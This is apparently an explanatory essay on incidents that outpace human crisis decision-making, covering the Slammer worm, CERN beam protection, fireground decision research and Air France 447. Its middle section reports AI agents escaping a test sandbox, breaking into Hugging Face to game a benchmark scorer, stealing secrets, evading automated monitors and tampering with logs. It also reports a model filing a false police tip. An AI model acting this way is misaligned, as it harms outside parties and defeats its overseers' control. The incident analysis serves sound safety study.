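# Machine-speed incidents and the limits of human crisis decision-making

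## What makes an incident too fast for a committee

A machine-speed incident does most of its damage before the people responsible for responding can detect it, decide what to do and act. Computer worms and automated markets have both caused such incidents, including the US flash crash of 2010, which occurred in automated markets. A government or large company usually handles a serious emergency through a crisis committee, a group of senior officials or executives who meet to decide jointly. This is slower, because the members have to contact each other before they can start on the problem.

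The decision cycle is the chain of steps from event to response. Someone detects the event, works out what it is, gathers the people with authority, gets their decision and transmits the order, and someone else carries it out. Detection lag is the time in this cycle before anyone able to respond knows that something has happened.

There are two ways to handle an incident that moves faster than the cycle. People can shorten the cycle with better alarms, fewer colleagues to consult, or a duty officer who may act alone. Or they can decide in advance how to respond to a particular event and leave a machine or a subordinate to carry out the response.

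### The basic inequality

People can contain an incident only if

detection + understanding + convening + deciding + transmitting + acting < time until the harm becomes irreversible

where the clock on both sides starts with the incident itself. The condition is necessary and no more than that, since a committee can meet it and still decide wrongly.

Engineers who protect fast machinery design to the same condition. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, states it for the Large Hadron Collider, the 26.7-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN collides beams of protons. The total time to detect a fault, evaluate it, send a signal, move an actuator and bring the machine to a safe state must be shorter than the time from the start of the fault to the point where this protection can no longer prevent the damage. Sakharov asks for a margin between the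 two times, because models err and equipment degrades. Emergency planners can easily leave out the time the machine needs to reach a safe state after the actuator has moved. The response time includes no allowance for people to meet and decide, because the system acts by comparing readings with preset conditions.

Some beam faults become unacceptable within one or a few turns of the ring, and a proton near the speed of light completes a turn in about 90 microseconds. The fastest faults occur while the beam enters or leaves the ring, and even dedicated electronics cannot respond to them in time. For these faults, CERN relies on absorbers and collimators, solid blocks already in place that intercept the stray beam with no detection step.

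One fault can also have several deadlines. A stray beam may warm a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting, and only later damage the metal. A response that comes too late to keep the magnet superconducting may still prevent that damage, so any claim that a response is too late needs to specify which harm it is too late to prevent.

A small model in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on computer security, gives an idea of what a slow final step costs. Time to harm and time to detection are both random, averaging 50 and 10 seconds, and mitigation then takes a fixed m seconds. The chance of preventing the harm is

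P = γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm)

where α is the rate at which harm arrives (0.02 per second) and γ the rate of detection (0.10 per second). The fraction is the chance that detection beats harm, and the exponential is the chance that harm then holds off for another m seconds. With instant mitigation, defenders prevent 83% of cases; with a 30-second delay, 46%. Perfect, instantaneous detection would lift the 46% only to 55%. The rates are invented, but the shape of the formula does not depend on them. Put a ten-minute meeting in place of the 30 seconds and the chance falls to about one in 200,000, and a better alarm barely changes it.

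### What delay costs when harm doubles

Delay is most expensive when harm grows by doubling. If the number of affected machines doubles every d seconds, then after T seconds it stands at

N(T) = N0 × 2^(T/d)

where N0 is the number at the start. The formula holds until saturation, when the growth runs short of new victims or of capacity to reach them.

The standard case is Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that appeared slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, around half past midnight in New York. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic logs, including those of a block of unused internet addresses, where almost any packet was suspect. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and fitted into a single 404-byte packet. It needed no reply from its target,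 so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, the worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, had to wait for each target to answer. Slammer reached its full scanning rate, over 55 million probes per second across the internet, in about three minutes. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in total.

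The doubling time comes from the preliminary technical report on the outbreak. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put it at 8.5 seconds, give or take one, during the first minute. One minute then contains 60/8.5, or about seven, doublings, and 2^(60/8.5) is 133. A defender who acts a minute later faces roughly 130 times as many infected machines. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, and the same delays cost far less:

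| Delay | Growth, Slammer | Growth, Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.3 times | under 1% |
| 1 minute | about 130 times | 2% |
| 2 minutes | about 18,000 times | 4% |
| 10 minutes | saturated | 21% |
| 1 hour | saturated | 3.1 times |

The factor of 130 is approximate. Given the stated error of one second either way in the doubling time, a minute's delay allows anything from 80-fold to 256-fold growth. The technical report also estimates that each infected machine infected about seven others per minute. If every new victim began scanning at once, infections would double every six seconds and grow by a factor of about 1,100 per minute. All of these rates are too fast for a committee. Even at 8.5 seconds per doubling, growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes only about 16 doublings, or about two minutes and 20 seconds.

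System administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. Conditions for blocking were about as good as they get, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little else needed. Had Slammer attacked web servers, the block might have done more harm than the worm. Moore and colleagues found that the filters relieved the overloaded networks but did not limit the spread, because nearly every susceptible machine was already infected. Relieving the overload still mattered, because Slammer's traffic alone, without any destructive payload, knocked out cash machines and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals and led airlines to cancel flights. The effective time to prevent infection was about six months earlier, when Microsoft released a patch.

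Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how quickly a defence would have to work. They define reaction time as the time to detect the worm, pass the warning to every participant and switch on the block. Their model of the spread is the one epidemiologists use for simple infections:

di/dt = β i (1 − i), with β = rN/2^32

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 is the number of possible addresses. While i is small, the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. The factor (1 − i) slows the growth as fewer uninfected machines remain.

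For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. In the simulations, blacklisting worked only with reaction times of up to 20 minutes, because it blocks the address of each infected machine and has to do so before that machine finds its next victim. Content filtering worked with reaction times of up to two hours, because it blocks any packet that carries the worm's signature, so a single detection protects everybody. Success meant that at most 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

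Faster worms leave much less time to react. To hold the infection to 10% at 100 probes per second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes per second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer sent 4,000 probes per second across 75,000 vulnerable machines, which in the model is equivalent to about 830 per second across 360,000. A defence would therefore have had around two minutes, even with a filter on every path through the internet. With filters only at the 100 best-connected networks, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, a worm sending 100 probes per second still reached 18% of its targets even when the filters reacted in under a second. Reacting faster would not have helped, because the worm was spreading through the 0.3% of paths without filters.

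### Three things that "fast" can mean

The word covers fast individual actions, fast spread and a short time to irreversible harm. Discussions of AI incidents tend to run them together.

The speed of individual actions is the easiest kind to observe. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, recounts that AI agents took thousands of separate actions at machine speed in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. But a high rate of action does not by itself set a deadline. A program might guess passwords thousands of times an hour for a week before one works, so a committee that meets on the third day still has time to act.

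In a fast-spreading incident, the number of affected systems grows quickly, as it did with Slammer. This usually shortens the time to irreversible harm, but not always. A worm could infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes, then stop scanning and lie dormant. People would then have days or months before the damage, provided they knew the worm was there. Moore and colleagues thought that identifying such an attack would take hours or days, and that investigators might never find many of the infected machines.

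An incident can quickly cause irreversible harm without spreading, as when a proton beam damages a single component. Industrial plants offer slower examples. *RISK* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, calls a process "too late to recover" if, at the moment of detection, the installed recovery procedure can no longer return it to its intended state within the allotted time without breaching a safety or operating limit. This may happen even when the alarm and the recovery procedure both work as designed. Under this definition, an emergency shutdown counts as a failure to recover, even if it prevents an explosion. Whether harm is irreversible therefore depends partly on which remedies the responders have ready.

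The right-hand side of the inequality contains only the time to irreversible harm. Fast actions and fast spread matter to the extent that they shorten that time, or make the incident harder to understand and so increase the left-hand side.

### Deciding in advance

A circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that automatically pauses or disconnects a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It is a type of pre-authorised automatic response, an action that people approve beforehand and a machine carries out on a given trigger without a further human decision. Under pre-delegated authority, a person still decides. Leaders give a named subordinate permission to act when the leaders cannot decide in time themselves. This removes the time needed to convene from the inequality, but not the time needed to understand the incident and decide what to do.

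In its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects engineered safety systems to keep a nuclear facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start, adjust or disable them. Those operators are trained for such events and already on site. A committee whose members are at home or on a plane cannot reasonably plan to respond faster.

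For cyber defence, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, nobody can meaningfully approve each action, and the organisation must either authorise a class of actions beforehand or forbid the machine to take them. Ghanem calls the authorised class an action envelope. An accountable person sets its bounds, and people audit the results. To limit the harm from mistakes, the actions must be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate, such as blocking a suspicious source with a block that expires by itself. Some incidents may call for a drastic, irreversible response before anyone can review it, but Ghanem would still forbid the machine to take that action.

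An automatic response can fire when it should not (a false trip) or fail to fire when it should (a missed trip). At CERN, a missed trip can wreck equipment, while a false trip mostly wastes experiment time, so designers guard against missed trips first. Sakharov adds that frequent false trips can hide real faults. The two errors are not always so easy to rank in other fields, since a needless shutdown of a hospital's network, for example, is itself an emergency.

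Security teams already automate detection and many scripted reactions, but according to *BlueSTAR*, human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated giving part of that judgement to a language model, using 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 of the attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate a machine or user without human approval if it was confident in its verdict, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model dismissed alerts on real attacks as harmless. It also took 16 containment actions a day, two of them against innocent targets, including an engineer who was working on an incident. A stricter confidence threshold cut the wrongful actions to 1.3 a day.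 The human delays were simulated from working-hours figures, so human review would probably perform worse against night or weekend attacks.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the idea to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the effective control of those responsible for it. Its framework uses circuit breakers for accidental cases, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise. Like market halts, these are designed to be reset quickly. When an AI system deliberately resists control, the framework uses escalating measures that people authorise step by step, because an adversary adapts to a fixed rule. This reasoning is sound when there is time to authorise each step, but Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. If a deliberate one did, step-by-step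 authorisation would be too slow, as would any other committee decision.

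## How fast AI incidents have moved and how long people took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its own next step. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the test would show the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, did some of it.

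### The clocks of the July 2026 incident

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The times of the first and last actions in the campaign against Hugging Face come from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the passage that gives them. The "package server" is an internal OpenAI service from which agents could install software.

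| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | Left the first message for other agents on the package server | |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | An alert reached on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
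| 4 July, late | Overloaded the server until it failed | |
| 5 July, 19:50 | | OpenAI opened a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server | |
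| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on such a server | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were active inside OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI |
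| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | | The companies connected the two cases |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part |

May is when the agents began to communicate, but one had already written a file to the package server on 20 April.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, investigated the incident separately. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. The investigators told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to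 learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept those answers.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The successful ones let the agents run code on 41 production servers and copy four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark and a similar one.

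### Why the dates differ

Published accounts date the start of the intrusion to 8, 9 or 11 July, or to the week of 13 July, mostly because they count different events as the start. OpenAI begins its account on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face counts from 9 July because it also recovered the agents' actions on an outside machine, a customer's workload at the cloud company Modal, which they used as a base. Its full timeline covers four and a half days. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the same timeline's figure of "two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which fits a start early on 11 July. The Stack, which had only the first disclosure to go on, placed the breach in the week of 13 July.

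The count also depends on which dates are included. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, 4,914 of the recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. About 12,700 took place from 11 to 13 July.

The date when Hugging Face detected the attack is less certain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so on Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Counting back from the last recovered action puts detection on Saturday 11 July. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that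 Hugging Face's security software had connected the warning signs but failed to alert the on-call team. Both dates could be right if the software flagged the attack on Saturday and people learned of it on Monday, though this is only an inference from the dates. In that case, the detection lag ended on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

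### Fast actions, slow incident

The agents' 17,600 actions over four and a half days average one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, they took 7,677, or one every 11 seconds. That is too fast for anybody to approve each action, but it is the combined rate of hundreds of agents, and it is far slower than Slammer, which sent thousands of probes per second from a single machine. The whole incident lasted long enough for people to hold a meeting while it was still under way.

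| Interval | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May to first command at Hugging Face | about 46 days | Passing on what one team knew |
| Alert of 27 June to first command at Hugging Face | 14 days | A decision not to stop |
| First command at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert | 7 days 20 hours | Detection |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to the link with OpenAI | 4 days | Attribution |
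| Alert of 19 July to first steps to stop the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes | Understanding and deciding |

The longest interval began in late May, when a team saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know of the board or grasp what the agents' communication meant. They treated the incident as a server compromise, and within about a day they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations with the same models, and the agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

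Detection worked on 27 June. The on-call staff received the alert, traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run, and a quicker alarm would not have changed that advice.

On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to act on an alert, and the agents gained further access in that time. The alert came at 12:03, which was about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine running their test environment. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at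 a weekend, as did the busiest day at Hugging Face. Four dates are too few to show that weekend staffing was to blame, but an organisation that measures its response only on weekdays would miss any weekend delay.

Attribution was slow partly because each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI spoke to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

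AI both slowed and sped up the analysis of the attack. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

OpenAI has since set deadlines for responding to its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. If these deadlines had applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. The rule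 also makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to catch this behaviour while studying the incident, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

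Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In a smaller case in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

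A model can submit a web form in seconds, and this incident did not spread to other systems or lead to a further attack. It still took far longer to detect than the one at Hugging Face. One likely reason is that the OpenAI agents crashed a server and set off network alarms, while a single form submission looks like ordinary browsing. A faster committee would not have helped in Philadelphia, because nobody had noticed anything to report to it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions without anyone having to notice them.

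### AI-assisted intrusions in autumn 2026

In both of these cases, the AI acted without anyone directing it to attack. Criminals also direct AI agents at targets, and on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

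Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was about eight times that of the spring. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count measures how many attacks succeed and are discovered, not how quickly each one unfolded.

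The most useful measure of an intrusion's speed is the time between first access and spread through the network, because that is how long defenders have to contain it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, the agents ran their first command on a production server at 16:07 on 11 July. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, they had full control of the underlying machine at 19:53, 3 hours 46 minutes later, and administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) at 22:43, 6 hours 36 minutes after the first command. The start and end times used to calculate these intervals come from different companies' logs. OpenAI says the agents went from one server to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

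Skilled human criminals can be just as quick. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* notes that some ransomware gangs compromise a network within hours without any AI. Kaspersky sells security products and benefits when threats seem urgent, but this remark makes the AI attack look less exceptional. The company expects such speed to become normal, because an agent can try hundreds of routes in the time a person tries five.

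A few hours can be enough for a security team to respond, though it is a short time for a committee. Human review took a median of about 29 minutes in the *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* simulation. At that speed, Hugging Face could have isolated the first server more than three hours before the agents took control of the machine it was running on, provided somebody had seen the alert on a Saturday.

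### Too slow, or not paying attention?

OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A commentary in SC Media similarly urges defenders to search their own systems for weaknesses at machine speed, before attackers do. On this view, human response is already too slow, and the July incident was a mild example because the agents were only looking for benchmark material. An attacker intent on destruction could have done a lot of damage in the 13 hours it took these agents to spread.

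The opposing view is that ordinary monitoring and good security practice would have been enough. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its moves as familiar. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the same flaws. To gain control of several clusters, the agents relied on an account that somebody had mistakenly given excessive rights. The British agency's judgement about the autumn attacks also supports this view.

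For the period before 11 July, the evidence better supports the second view, and this was hardly a machine-speed incident. OpenAI had about 46 days after the first sighting, and two weeks after the June alert, in which one informed person with authority could have halted the evaluation. Preventing every breakout would have been harder because the agents used previously unknown flaws, but stopping the run did not require knowing about those flaws.

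Those warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A laboratory that stops work for every odd alert will often stop needlessly, and staff under pressure to finish evaluations may start to dismiss alerts. But a needless pause in a benchmark run only wastes some computing time and delays the work, which is minor compared with a break-in at another company, so a low threshold for pausing is easy to justify here.

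The case for automatic containment is stronger for the period after the agents got inside Hugging Face, because the company had to respond within hours, at a weekend, and its own software failed to wake anyone. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood found the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their actions. A laboratory that replaced its human reviewers with faster software would rely on the kind of check these agents tried hardest to evade.

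Good practice may also protect less as models improve. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately left a way in. A setup error gave them some extra initial access. The network also had no active defenders, so the test did not measure whether an alert security team would have caught them in time.

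## How people decide in seconds and minutes

An experienced person can often make a sound decision in under a minute, without holding a meeting or comparing options. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, the study of how experts decide at work, have documented this among firefighters, nurses and military commanders. Their findings suggest how short the understanding and deciding steps of the decision cycle can be, and how much the person must have learned beforehand.

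### Recognition on the fire ground

The best-known studies come from the psychologist Gary Klein, who began with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every decision point, counting 156 moments across the incidents when the officer could have acted differently.

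At 127 of the decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew from experience what to do. The researchers had expected to hear about hard choices between options, but commanders weighed options against each other in fewer than 12% of cases, and many did not feel that they had made a decision. Commanders made 122 of the decisions (78%) in less than a minute.

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The commander matches cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof, to a type of fire known from experience. The match brings to mind a typical action and an expectation of what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action. The commander goes ahead if the imagined action works, and otherwise adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical action.

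One commander went through four options in this way in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. He imagined fitting the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A standard strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. He then remembered that the belts firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders can be buckled from behind. He used one, but it was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a rope would have been better. People who consider one option at a time can find a workable action quickly, but they may never think of the best one.

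The study relied on memory, and the researchers counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They studied how commanders decided but did not score whether the decisions were right. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and in the management of offshore oil installations.

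The exception in the data is a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had never dealt with a fire of that scale. Several departments had to work together, at first without the clearly designated commander that incident command is meant to provide. At this fire, 15 of 22 decisions took longer than two minutes, and some took hours of consultation. At all the other incidents combined, 4 of 134 decisions took longer than two minutes. The data don't show how much of the delay came from novelty and how much from deciding in a group, but a crisis committee handling a new kind of AI incident would face both.

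Even the fast decisions would have been too slow for Slammer, which grew about 130-fold in a minute. But people would have had plenty of time to make them during the hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

### What time pressure does to analysis

Comparing five options on six criteria takes 30 separate judgements, and each may need information that nobody has yet gathered. Klein and colleagues found three earlier lines of experiment on how time pressure affects such analysis. In studies by Zakay and Wooler and by Rouse, people trained in formal decision methods performed better when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that the methods helped when time was short. Howell found in two experiments that time pressure made people worse at applying their own decision rules and contributed to a more intuitive approach.

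The fire commanders limited their search for information in a similar way. They rarely compared options, and when they did, they used one or a few criteria, such as speed and risk. They also had to judge when to stop looking. One commander was walking round a burning factory to assess it when he saw flames coming through a wall, and he ordered hoses onto them without finishing the circuit. Another went into a restaurant's lower basement to find the fire before calling for hoses, then had to climb several flights of stairs to fetch the crew and lead them back while the fire kept burning.

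A crisis plan that tells responders to score several options against a list of criteria is likely to fail when they have only minutes. Planners can do most of that comparison beforehand and give responders a short list of actions, each with the signs that it is needed.

### When fast intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

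- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of an action.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice, with feedback that is rapid and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood test comes back positive, although they may struggle to explain how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because the price already reflects any valid public information. An environment can be regular and still involve chance, as in poker, where good bets make money over many hands even though any one of them can lose.

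People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement meets the conditions. It depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and weak information can be highly consistent. Kahneman and Klein recommend examining the environment and the person's history of learning it. By that test, even veteran firefighters had no basis for intuition in a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on the structural supports, because they had never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves.

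### Could anyone have intuition about a new kind of AI incident?

An incident like the one in July 2026 partly meets the first condition. Much of the break-in relied on techniques that security staff know well, such as moving between servers with stolen credentials. An experienced responder could recognise these and isolate a machine within minutes. But responders would not learn from ordinary intrusions that hundreds of agents may share notes through a package server, or attack another company to cheat on a test. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise". They consider it normal in most professions, and warn that neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

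The second condition is even harder to meet. Few people have handled even one such incident, and the next may involve a more capable model that behaves differently. Feedback is also slow. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue on 27 June could not have learned until 20 July, 23 days later, that the same run had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Until then, their advice may have looked correct because no disaster was visible.

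People have intuitions even about situations they have never experienced. They match the situation to the nearest thing they know, which on 27 June may have been a harmless fault in a test run. This is a guess about what the staff were thinking, but it fits their advice to carry on.

Experts can also notice that a situation matches nothing they know. In another of Klein's cases, a fire officer sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire, with little effect. The house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, also acted on a mismatch when he judged in 1983 that a missile alarm was false.

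The fire officer did not need to know what was wrong before leaving the house, because leaving for a few minutes would have done little harm if he had been mistaken. Pausing an evaluation unnecessarily would also do little harm. Laboratory staff could learn to spot mismatches because they can watch normal runs every day, even though serious incidents are rare. It would be much harder to train them to say what an unfamiliar agent was trying to do.

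Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical rules beat human judgement in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. But designers need a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change to build a good rule. A first-of-its-kind incident offers neither, so handing the judgement to a statistical rule would not remove the difficulty. A cruder rule, such as pausing any run that gains unexplained internet access, needs no past cases because it does not try to predict what the agents will do.

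### Taking over from a machine

Fire commanders work on the problem from the start and learn from the effect of each order, while people who supervise automation join late. These supervisors may lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and where it is heading, because the machine has been doing the work that would have taught them this. Kahneman and Klein point to evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias.

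This can happen to airline pilots in cruise without any laziness on their part. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes crews who monitor the autopilot with confidence because it performs so well, and give most of their attention to weather, route and fuel. If the autopilot fails, they have to notice the fault, drop their current plan and work out what is happening, which is slow and demanding.

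A person taking over from an automated system needs time to take the controls and time to understand the situation well enough to use them. Britain's nuclear regulator expects safety systems to manage for 30 minutes without an operator, which leaves time for both. A standard that measured only how quickly someone took the controls would have rated the crew of Air France 447 highly, even though they did not understand that the plane had stalled.

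### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at night and at about 35,000 feet. The captain went to rest, leaving the cockpit to two copilots with 6,547 and 2,936 hours of flying experience. The less experienced one was flying. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The BEA took the following times from the flight recorders.

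| Time (UTC) | Time since autopilot loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnected; the flying copilot took the controls and raised the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 s | The left speed display recovered; the aircraft was near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:50 | 45 s | The second copilot began calling the captain |
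| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the flying copilot continued to raise the nose |
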